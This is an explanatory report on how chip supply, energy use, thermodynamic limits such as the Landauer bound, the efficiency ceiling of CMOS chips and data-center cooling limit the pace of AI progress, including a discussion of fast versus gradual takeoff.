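# How physical and energy constraints bear on the speed of AI progress

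## What does AI progress draw from the physical world?

Training a modern AI model takes weeks or months of calculation on thousands of specialized chips, and the finished model needs more calculation for every answer it produces. *Compute* is the usual word for this calculation and for the hardware that performs it. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition. FLOP/s is the number of these steps a chip or data center performs per second. Each step runs on a chip, uses electricity and produces heat, so compute depends on chip factories, power plants and cooling equipment, and on how fast people can build them.

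Experts disagree about how much this dependence slows AI progress. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review to which over 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, for instance because of energy shortages. They find it just as conceivable that progress continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically because AI speeds up AI research.

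### The uses of compute

Developers spend compute on training, on experiments and on serving users. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. Experiments before a final training run include training small models to compare methods, generating artificial training data, and training some models that the company never releases. Serving users, or *inference*, means running the finished model on their requests.

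The final training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of spending on research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with about 10 percent going to final runs. They found shares of 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the totals. Final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

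Serving users takes roughly as much compute as all the research. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference (serving users). By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year. If the 2024 proportion still held, OpenAI's final training runs took only about a twentieth of its compute in 2025.

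This split affects the speed of progress because researchers find better algorithms through experiments. A lab that wants to run more experiments can, within days and without building anything, use chips that were serving users, though it gives up revenue.

### From the chip factory to the power connection

The physical chain starts in the chip factories of TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that prints the processors for NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, or *accelerators*. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra accelerator has two processor dies, each about as large as the printing equipment allows, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed the processors data fast enough to keep them busy. A separate manufacturing step, called advanced packaging, joins the dies and memory into one unit. The finished accelerator has 208 billion transistors and draws up to 1,400 watts, about as much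 as a small space heater.

Server makers then mount the accelerators in racks, which go into data centers. NVIDIA's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors and is entirely liquid-cooled. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for finding these data centers in satellite images relies on the equipment around the buildings: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Sites come into service in stages, over months or years. They typically cost about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, and computing hardware accounts for about two thirds of that cost.

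Computing requires every link, including both finished racks and a building with power, so the scarcest item sets the pace.

Because every site needs power, the industry often measures compute in gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts to run. OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough power for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

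### Effective compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. To put hardware and methods on one scale, researchers use *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. For a training run:

effective compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds in use × algorithmic efficiency

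Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy centers on this measure. In his example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software, so algorithmic efficiency would have risen tenfold.

Since the terms multiply, their yearly growth factors multiply too. Epoch AI fitted trends to the largest training runs since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the speed of each chip by 1.41, and the length of the run by 1.53:

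1.69 × 1.41 × 1.53 ≈ 3.6

A direct fit to total training compute gives about 4.2, somewhat higher than 3.6, because the records for many models lack one of the three components. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at a factor of about 3.5 a year, though other estimates differ considerably. On these numbers, effective compute grows about thirteenfold a year (3.6 × 3.5), and the physical terms contribute about half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

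Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, when they reach about nine months, because starting later with better chips and methods would beat training for longer. The factor for run length in the product would then be 1, and yearly growth would fall from 13-fold to about 8-fold.

The formula doesn't include the source of the algorithmic gains. If researchers can find better algorithms only by running large experiments, the last term depends on the others, and a shortage of chips would slow progress both directly and by slowing the search for better algorithms.

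### From one gigawatt to a training run

The conversion from power to training compute is another product:

training compute = facility power × share reaching the chips × FLOP per joule × utilization × seconds

Much of a data center's power does not reach its accelerators. Working from the specifications of NVIDIA's GB200 systems, Epoch AI estimates that a server draws 1.53 watts for every watt its accelerators use, since it also contains ordinary processors and networking. Equipment outside the servers multiplies this by 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4 at peak. The facility therefore draws 2.44 watts for every watt its accelerators use, so about 41 percent of its power reaches them, or 410 megawatts out of 1 gigawatt.

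Those systems use the Blackwell accelerator, which NVIDIA rates at a peak of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and a maximum power of 1,200 watts. The peak applies to numbers stored in 8 bits, the format that, to the best of Epoch AI's knowledge, most frontier training runs use. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing the peak by the power gives 4.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Multiplying that by 410 million joules per second gives the site's peak of 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

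No training run sustains the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. *Utilization* is the fraction of peak arithmetic that goes into the model. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for the main phase of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives measured values for NVIDIA's B300, a recent chip, of 21 percent in steady running and 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. The middle of the assumed range, 25 percent, may be too high, since the B300 measurement is relative to the chip's 16-bit peak, and 8-bit arithmetic raises the peak without speeding up every other part of the work.

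A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, which gives:

1.7 × 10²¹ × 0.25 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The same steps work for Rubin, the accelerator in NVIDIA's newest racks. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the chip, and the company's comparisons use a figure of 1,800 watts per chip. The table applies the 41 percent share to both chips, although that share comes from the older system.

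| Step | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 1 GW | 1 GW |
| Power at the chips | 410 MW | 410 MW |
| Number of chips | about 340,000 | about 230,000 |
| FLOP per joule, 8-bit peak | 4.2 × 10¹² | 9.7 × 10¹² |
| Peak of the site, FLOP/s | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 4.0 × 10²¹ |
| 100 days at 25% utilization | 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 8.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

One chip generation thus more than doubles what a fixed power supply can do.

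NVIDIA's own figure for Rubin is higher. Its illustrative inference scenario fits 40,000 of the chips into a 100-megawatt site, which scales to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s per gigawatt. The scenario assumes very low cooling overhead and power management that fits more chips under the site's limit, so its figure is optimistic. A one-gigawatt site running for 100 days yields between 2 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP across both chips, both densities and the full range of utilization.

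### Takeoff speed and two arguments about it

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Writers choose different start and end points, which makes their numbers hard to compare. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom measures from human-level AI to superintelligence. Davidson starts earlier, at AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and stops at AI that could automate all of them.

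Davidson's simplest estimate of the time from the first kind of AI to the second is the extra effective compute that training needs, in orders of magnitude, divided by the yearly growth in effective compute. Davidson's best guess is that training needs four more orders of magnitude, a factor of 10,000, though anything from one to eight seems plausible. With human investment alone, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition takes eight years. When AI also does part of the research in the model, the best guess falls to five years, and the median over many simulations with varied inputs is about three. Davidson guesses that the later step from AI that matches human professionals to superintelligence takes less than a year.

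The case for a gradual takeoff rests on the time it takes to build hardware. Capabilities have risen as developers used more compute, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that new algorithms matter mainly because they let developers use still more of it. More compute requires more chips, buildings and grid connections, which can't be built in a week even if a very capable AI designs them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* states the argument formally. It measures capability by the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. That result depends on an assumption that rules out runaway software progress from the start, and the paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. Past data are of limited help in testing it because compute and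 time horizons have both grown at steady rates, which is consistent with more than one causal explanation.

The case for a fast takeoff is that better training methods are software, which can run on existing chips as soon as it is written. If AI systems could do the research that produces these methods, a lab could run many copies of them on hardware it already has. Each improvement would yield better AI researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner, and capabilities could climb steeply while the stock of chips hardly changed. This is called a software intelligence explosion. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab writing as a guest for Epoch AI, says one crux is whether algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If the important ones help only at large scale, AI researchers would have to wait for the same scarce chips as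 human researchers, and the slow growth of hardware would hold back software too.

### Ceilings and build rates

A *ceiling* is a level that nobody can pass with a given technology, or on a given planet, however long they wait. It affects how far AI progress could go. A *build rate* is how fast the stock of chips, power plants or data centers can grow, which affects how quickly that progress can happen.

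Physics sets several limits on computing. Erasing one bit must release a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit. CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all of today's processors, has tighter limits of its own. A coolant can carry only so much heat away from each square centimeter of chip, and the Earth can radiate only so much heat into space without warming. Build rates limit the supply of chip factories, memory and packaging lines, gas turbines, transformers and grid connections, which have a waiting list called the interconnection queue. Money, workers and time ease all of these build constraints, at different speeds. Cooling and electricity are subject to both kinds of limit, since a site can wait two years for equipment that is nowhere near any physical limit.

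According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If there were a ceiling a million times above the present level, the industry would take about 15 years to reach it at that rate, and a forecaster interested in the next three years could ignore it. A shortage of electrical transformers, however, could halve growth next year without changing the ceiling. A distant ceiling is therefore no evidence for a slow takeoff, and a low build rate is evidence for one only to the extent that software cannot keep improving on existing chips.

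Single training runs face a much nearer limit. A run can grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips for a while by using a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one frontier run used about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. Using every AI chip on Earth would multiply that share by 40. After that, the largest run could grow faster than the stock only by running longer or more efficiently.

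## How much energy must a computation use, and how close are today's chips to the minimum?

In 1961, IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived the minimum heat released by erasing one bit. NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator uses about 36 million times this much energy for each 8-bit operation. CMOS chips will reach their own efficiency limit well before they get down to Landauer's minimum. A published estimate puts that limit at about 120 times Rubin's efficiency in FLOP per joule, with a wide margin of error.

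### The Landauer limit

The derivation needs one bit of memory and the second law of thermodynamics. Picture the bit as a particle that sits in one of two wells with a barrier between them. The left well means 0 and the right well means 1. Physicists measure the disorder of such a system by its entropy:

S = −k Σ p ln p

Here p is the probability of each state and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0, whatever it was before. It then has only one possible state, with probability 1, so its entropy is zero.

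The second law says that total entropy can't fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least the k ln 2 that the bit lost. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore:

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The minimum is the same whatever the memory is made of, but it assumes that the old value is lost. If another part of the machine still holds a copy, a circuit can use the copy to reset the bit with less energy than this minimum.

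### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested the limit directly for about fifty years because 10⁻²¹ joules of heat is too little to measure with ordinary instruments. Physicists eventually tested it by calculating the heat from a particle's recorded path and the known forces on it.

Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe such an experiment with a glass bead two micrometers across in water. A laser beam that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second gave the bead two wells. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT, where kT is roughly the energy of random thermal motion. They then moved the water so that it dragged the bead into the left well, and raised the barrier again. They ran each version a few hundred times. The average heat released fell as the erasure got slower, and their fit gives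 0.72 kT for an infinitely slow erasure, compared with the theoretical value of kT ln 2, or about 0.69 kT.

The erasure in this experiment was incomplete because some beads ended up in the wrong well. Incomplete erasure has a lower minimum energy, only 0.19 kT at a success rate of 80 percent. The team therefore averaged over the successful runs alone, which is an approximation.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer avoided the problem in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014). Their camera located a fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds, and electrodes then pushed it as if it were sitting in a double well with a barrier of 13 kT, too high for stray crossings. Full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work. In a control experiment, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but left out the tilt that forces the particle into one well, and the work fell to 0.05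 kT. This control is the best evidence that the work is needed to erase the bit and that manipulating a bit without erasing it can take almost none.

*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, Lambson and Dhuey, 2014) tested the limit with tiny magnets, which are much closer to computer memory than beads in water and could serve as real storage. The measured dissipation was consistent with the limit within two standard deviations.

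Single runs of the bead experiments often released less than kT ln 2, but this doesn't violate the limit, which applies only to averages. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, also covers bits that take less than kT ln 2 to erase on average. These don't violate the limit either, because their two states differ in size. A particle's own entropy increases when it moves into the larger well, which offsets part of the energy needed for erasure.

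*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) studied a vortex, a small whirl of current in a superconductor, that hops between two sites in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. The work per cycle was as low as four times the Landauer limit at that temperature, or about 1.6 × 10⁻²² joules, which is less than the limit at room temperature. Because a steady oscillating force moved the vortex, the experiment measured the work needed to switch a bit back and forth, and only simulations connect that measurement to erasure.

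Amir (2026) points out in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that refrigeration also offsets much of the gain. Even an ideal refrigerator working between 4.2 and 300 kelvin multiplies total energy use by 300/4.2, or about 71. This raises the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin exactly to its room-temperature value, and real refrigerators need more energy than ideal ones.

### What speed and reliability add

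The limit assumes infinitely slow erasure. In the bead experiment, the heat was about kT × (ln 2 + 8.15/t), where t is the duration in seconds, so a ten-second erasure produced 1.5 kT of heat, more than twice the minimum. Jun and colleagues found the same inverse dependence on time. Faster erasure also produces more heat in transistors, but the constant 8.15 doesn't apply to them because they respond much faster than beads in water. For one pair of sites in the vortex experiment, the work per cycle was about ten times higher at 100 kilohertz than at 0.3 kilohertz.

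Reliable computation requires energy barriers well above the Landauer limit. Thermal noise carries a bit over a barrier of height E with a probability of very roughly e^(−E/kT) at each opportunity. If a tenth of the 208 billion transistors in NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra switch two billion times a second, the chip makes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ switches a day. To limit noise to one error a day, the barrier must be about 57 kT, roughly 80 times the Landauer limit.

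Using a high barrier doesn't have to release that much heat. Bérut and colleagues raised and lowered theirs slowly and lost little energy. Ordinary chips lose more because they charge and discharge their transistors abruptly.

### Computing without erasure

The Landauer limit applies only to computing steps that destroy information. An AND gate takes two bits and returns a single bit, which is 1 only if both inputs were 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. For random inputs, two bits of information go in and 0.81 bits come out, so a gate that discards its inputs must release at least 1.19 × kT ln 2 of heat.

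A gate that keeps its inputs along with its output is *reversible*, since the inputs can always be recovered, and it has no such minimum. Landauer thought this was a dead end because the saved inputs would soon fill the memory. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) describes how his colleague Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. The computer runs the program forward, copies the answer, and then runs the program backward, which returns all the intermediate memory to its original state without erasing anything. This takes twice as long, but in 1989 Bennett showed that a little extra memory removes much of the delay.

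Experiments support the principle. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which moving charge across a resistor without erasing known information dissipated far less energy than kT ln 2.

Storing the copied answer still requires blank memory. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, prove that a machine supplied with blank memory from outside can record any amount of information while releasing almost no heat. Erasing that memory for reuse is still subject to the limit. A data center constantly reuses its memory, so it can't avoid the limit altogether, but in principle it could spend that minimum energy only on erasing the results it discards, not on every step of the computation.

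For real circuits, the larger saving comes from recovering electrical energy. An ordinary chip connects a wire abruptly to its supply voltage V. A full cycle of charging and discharging a capacitance C then turns CV² into heat. *Adiabatic* circuits raise and lower the voltage gradually. If each ramp takes a time t much longer than the circuit's natural response time RC (resistance times capacitance), the loss per ramp is about

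CV² × RC/t

and the rest of the energy flows back to the power supply. Doubling the ramp time halves the loss, until leakage through the transistors takes over.

Recovering energy requires reversible logic as well as gradual voltage ramps. According to *RENESIS* (2026), charge can flow back out only along a path that exists once the circuit has un-computed its state. Otherwise the circuit loses the full CV². The extra lines and backward steps this requires also use energy and chip area, so the paper presents a design tool that compares this overhead with the energy recovered for each circuit.

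Slow chips suit AI better than they suit most computing, because AI work splits into many parallel calculations. Ten times as many chips at a tenth of the speed could do the same work for, ideally, a tenth of the energy. The obstacle is the cost of the extra chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the price of an H100, NVIDIA's leading accelerator at the time, at $30,000 and five years of its electricity at about $3,000. At those prices, replacing one chip with two at half speed would cost an extra $30,000 and save about $1,500 in electricity over five years. The trade looks better at a site that can't get more power.

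Working reversible chips still fall far short of what theory allows. In August 2025 Vaire Computing, a London start-up, tested one called Ice River, which used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley, quoted in eeNews Europe's *vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, said the logic was deliberately simple and unoptimized, consisting of shift registers and adders. The chip uses a 22-nanometer process, several generations older than those used for AI accelerators.

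Estimates of larger savings come from designs and calculations. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) gives an energy balance in which a circuit recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. FirstPrinciples, a physics magazine, cites theoretical gains of up to 4,000-fold. It also reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. A 30 percent saving is about equal to one year of ordinary progress in AI chips, so reversible computing probably won't affect the supply of AI compute this decade. It is the main reason to doubt that the CMOS ceiling will hold in the longer run.

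### The ceiling for ordinary CMOS

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a chip could become if it stays with conventional CMOS, in which each switch turns its stored energy into heat. Their model adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × wires × voltage²)

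They considered 4-bit floating-point operations, or FP4, because simpler arithmetic needs fewer transistors, and chose a range for each quantity.

| Quantity | Range in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | circuit for a 4-bit multiplier |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | about 2 today |
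| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | about 240 today |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | one per switch |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | about 0.7 today |

The transistor count starts from a published design for a 4-bit multiplier, whose 16 AND gates and 12 adders need 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a working chip switch in any one cycle, which gives the low figure of 30. The high figure allows for control circuits, which are a large part of a real chip. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. Ho and colleagues assume that at least a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic, which is still about ten times what a bare 16-bit multiplier would need. With these ranges, switching alone would allow between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J.

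Wires are harder to improve. Their capacitance per centimeter has hardly changed since 2007, because thinner wires have more resistance and better insulators tend to be too brittle for manufacturing. Shortening the wires depends on shrinking the transistors. Lowering the voltage offers the largest saving. Energy scales with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut energy use 49-fold. But some engineers cited by Ho and colleagues argue that practical circuits need about 0.5 volts, so 0.1 volts is optimistic.

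Leakage, the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off, matters little, so the model leaves it out. With modern transistors, it would use about a hundredth of a watt across a chip the size of the H100, which draws 700 watts. Leakage would matter more at the lowest voltages.

Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way, so the ceiling could easily be anywhere from 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁶.

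That central estimate still uses 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or about 70,000 times the Landauer limit. At the middle of the model's ranges, a switch and its wire together use about 120 times the limit, and an operation takes about 300 switches, so it uses roughly 37,000 times the limit. The average over random draws is about twice as high, because the larger of the switch and wire energies dominates each sum. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes in only eight bits of information, so erasing the inputs could account for at most eight times the limit. The rest comes from using conventional circuits, and the Landauer limit has almost no direct bearing on how efficient they can get.

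To compare the ceiling with the H100's 16-bit performance, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits, as the size of a multiplier does. This gives a ceiling of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/J for 16-bit arithmetic, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J. In their summary, they give the remaining room for improvement as 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

The same rule puts the 8-bit ceiling at 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. Rubin, a 2026 accelerator, peaks at 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J in 8-bit arithmetic, a gap of about 120-fold. If switching to 4-bit numbers only doubles Rubin's speed but raises the ceiling fourfold, the gap widens to about 240-fold.

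Some of this room for improvement may be out of reach, because the model includes only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. Fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules today, over 30 times as much as a whole 16-bit operation. In *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory*, Chen, Leugering and colleagues (2024) argue that reading and writing memory accounts for most of the energy used in AI training. They propose memory cells that are easy to change early in training and become more stable later, and calculate energy savings of six to seven orders of magnitude for a very large AI model. The CMOS ceiling assumes separate memory and processing, so it would not apply to such hardware.

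### Why Sandia's limit looks so much closer

In a 2023 talk from Sandia National Laboratories, *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards say conventional CMOS is only about a factor of ten from its ultimate limit. The industry's roadmap has room for another twofold improvement by 2037. They expect perhaps another fourfold improvement after that before thermal noise starts to corrupt the signals. Michael Frank has promoted reversible computing since the 1990s and now works at Vaire, so he has an interest in conventional CMOS having little room left to improve.

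The tenfold figure covers only the energy of a single logic signal. Chips can also save energy by using fewer signals per operation, which depends on their *architecture*, the way they organize their work. Frank and Edwards compare two supercomputers that each led the world ranking, ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022. Efficiency rose about 41,600-fold between them, with a factor of 200 from better devices and 208 from better architecture. If devices have a factor of 10 left, a 200-fold total improvement would need another 20-fold from architecture, which is conceivable for chips that do little except multiply small numbers.

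Even so, the two estimates don't fully agree. Frank and Edwards expect the energy of a typical logic signal to level off around 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules by about 2030, while Ho and colleagues' central estimate is the same amount for an entire operation. The most pessimistic values in their ranges give 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules for a switch and its wire, still 14 times less than Frank and Edwards' figure for a signal. Part of the difference is definitional, because each of Frank and Edwards' signals drives several transistors at once. The rest reflects disagreement about how far engineers can shrink wires and lower voltages. Frank and Edwards' figures are closer to what manufacturers plan to build, so the lower half of Ho and colleagues' range seems more likely for chips that resemble today's.

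### How long the remaining room lasts

Ho and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency in FLOP/J doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but only about every 2.7 years since. The efficiency of graphics processors doing 32-bit arithmetic also doubled about every 2.7 years over the 15 years to 2023, or grew 29 percent a year. None of that growth came from lower precision, because the number format stayed the same.

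Part of the gain in AI chips' headline energy efficiency comes from a switch to lower-precision arithmetic. From the H100 (2022) to Rubin (2026), the headline figure rises from 1.4 × 10¹² to 9.7 × 10¹² FLOP/J, a 6.9-fold gain, or 62 percent a year. But the H100 figure is for 16-bit operations and the Rubin figure is for 8-bit operations. The H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP/J, so lower precision accounts for a factor of 2 and everything else for a factor of 3.4. With both chips compared at 8 bits, efficiency grew about 36 percent a year and doubled roughly every 2.3 years. This trend is rough because it is based on the peak ratings of only two chips.

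The gains from reducing numerical precision will run out soon. Going from 8 bits to 4 should double energy efficiency again, or somewhat more, provided that models still train well. After that, precision can be halved only twice more before each number is a single bit.

Dividing the 8-bit gap by these growth rates gives the time left:

| CMOS ceiling | Gap from Rubin | Years at 36% a year | Years at a 2.7-year doubling |
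|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation low | 24-fold | 10 | 12 |
| Central estimate | 120-fold | 16 | 19 |
| One standard deviation high | 600-fold | 21 | 25 |

On the central estimate, conventional chips would reach their ceiling between about 2042 and 2045. Growth would probably slow well before then, since the last improvements tend to be the hardest, and there are signs that devices are already improving more slowly. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that in June 2026 IBM presented a manufacturing process that it says is up to 70 percent more energy-efficient than the one it showed in 2021. That is about 11 percent a year over five years, compared with an average of 24 percent a year for devices between ASCI Red and Frontier. IBM expects chips from the new process to reach the market in about five years at the earliest. If devices continue to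 improve at the slower pace, most of the gain will have to come from architecture.

Data centers can also save energy in ways that the chip ceiling doesn't cover. Because of overheads and idle time, the one-gigawatt site in the earlier example delivered only about a tenth of the arithmetic its power could support in theory. Better cooling and software could recover some of the shortfall without a new chip.

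Sales of AI computing power are growing about 2.5-fold a year, while efficiency at constant precision is growing about 1.36-fold. If both trends continue, each year's new chips will need about 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's.

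## Can the heat be removed?

A chip does no mechanical work and emits almost no light or radio waves, so nearly all the electricity that enters it leaves as heat. A data center that draws one gigawatt gives off about one gigawatt of heat. Each chip's heat has to pass through a few square centimeters of silicon, then leave the rack, the building, and eventually the planet.

### The chip

For a chip, the limiting quantity is power density, in watts per square centimeter. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra spreads 1,400 watts over two dies of at most 26 by 33 millimeters each, or about 80 watts per square centimeter. That is more than ten times the density of an electric stove burner, though the true figure is a little lower than 80 because the memory stacks use some of the power. The H100 of 2022 had about the same density, so NVIDIA doubled the power of its accelerators mainly by doubling the silicon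 area. Rubin, at 1,800 watts, reaches about 105 watts per square centimeter.

For decades, smaller transistors did not make chips hotter. In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained this by showing that if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor s and lower the voltage by the same factor, the heat per unit of area stays constant. The table compares this rule, known as Dennard scaling, with what happens when the voltage stays fixed.

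| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage and clock speed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × s² | × s² |
| Capacitance of each | ÷ s | ÷ s |
| Voltage | ÷ s | unchanged |
| Energy per switch (CV²) | ÷ s³ | ÷ s |
| Switches per second | × s | unchanged |
| Heat per area | unchanged | × s |

Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. At room temperature, the current through a switched-off transistor can rise as much as tenfold for every 60 millivolts that designers take off its switching threshold. After the mid-2000s, a generation that doubled the number of transistors (s = 1.41) could therefore produce about 41 percent more heat per square centimeter even at the same clock speed. Clock speeds leveled off around 2005. Frank and Edwards suggest that this also led, after some delay, to slower growth in supercomputer performance. The average performance of the 500 fastest machines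 grew about 460-fold per decade before 2013 and about 28-fold per decade afterward.

Designers now fit more transistors on a chip than they can run at once. *Dark silicon* is the part that must stay idle, or run slowly, to keep the chip cool. Frank and Edwards worked through the industry's roadmap, which would allow 14.6 times as much computation per unit of area by 2037 but only 2.03 times the energy efficiency. Using all of that computing capacity would raise heat per area about sevenfold (14.6 ÷ 2.03 ≈ 7.2), so a chip the size of the H100 would give off about 5,000 watts instead of 700. To hold the heat constant, designers would have to slow a 3.18-gigahertz clock to 440 megahertz or idle about six sevenths of the active circuits, so computation per area would only double.

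Better cooling can raise the limit. The temperature of a chip is roughly

chip temperature = coolant temperature + heat × thermal resistance

where thermal resistance is the number of degrees of difference needed to push one watt from the silicon into the coolant. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), modern accelerators slow themselves down at about 83 to 85°C, and direct liquid cooling typically runs 15 to 25 degrees below the chip. Removing 1,400 watts with a 25-degree difference takes a thermal resistance of 0.018 degrees per watt. Doubling the power would require half that resistance, or coolant 25 degrees colder.

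Laboratory cooling can handle much higher power densities than current chips produce. In 1981, David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford etched narrow water channels into the back of a silicon chip and removed 790 watts per square centimeter while the temperature rose 71 degrees. If the rise were limited to 25 degrees, the same channels would remove about 280 watts per square centimeter, more than three times the power density of Blackwell Ultra. That is less than the sevenfold increase in Frank and Edwards' example, so cooling alone could not make all the dark silicon usable.

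Spreading the work over more silicon avoids the problem but requires buying more silicon. The WSE-2, a chip about the size of a dinner plate made by the American company Cerebras, uses up to 23 kilowatts, but that is only about 50 watts per square centimeter. Stacking processors makes the problem worse, because several layers have to lose their heat through the same surface.

### The rack and the building

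Packing accelerators close together shortens the connections between them, and it also concentrates their heat. The flow of air or water needed to carry the heat away follows from

heat = flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

A cubic meter of water holds about 3,500 times as much heat per degree as a cubic meter of air. The table shows the flow each rack would need if the coolant warmed by 15 degrees on its way through.

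| Rack | Power | Air per second | Water per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | about 40 kW | 2.2 m³ | 0.6 liters |
| Blackwell | 120 kW | 6.7 m³ | 1.9 liters |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | about 200 kW | 11 m³ | 3.2 liters |
| Kyber, announced in 2025 | 600 kW | 33 m³ | 10 liters |

The Blackwell figure comes from *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026). The Vera Rubin figure is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the power of 72 accelerators at 1,800 watts each by 1.53, the factor Epoch AI found to account for the rest of the server in the previous generation. NVIDIA presented Kyber in March 2025 as a rack for 2027.

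The front of a rack has an area of about 1.3 square meters. To cool the H100 rack, air would have to blow through it at under 2 meters per second, which fans can manage. The Kyber rack would need air at 25 meters per second, the speed of a storm wind. Operators of the newest racks therefore have no practical alternative to liquid cooling, which can carry the heat away through a pipe a few centimeters wide.

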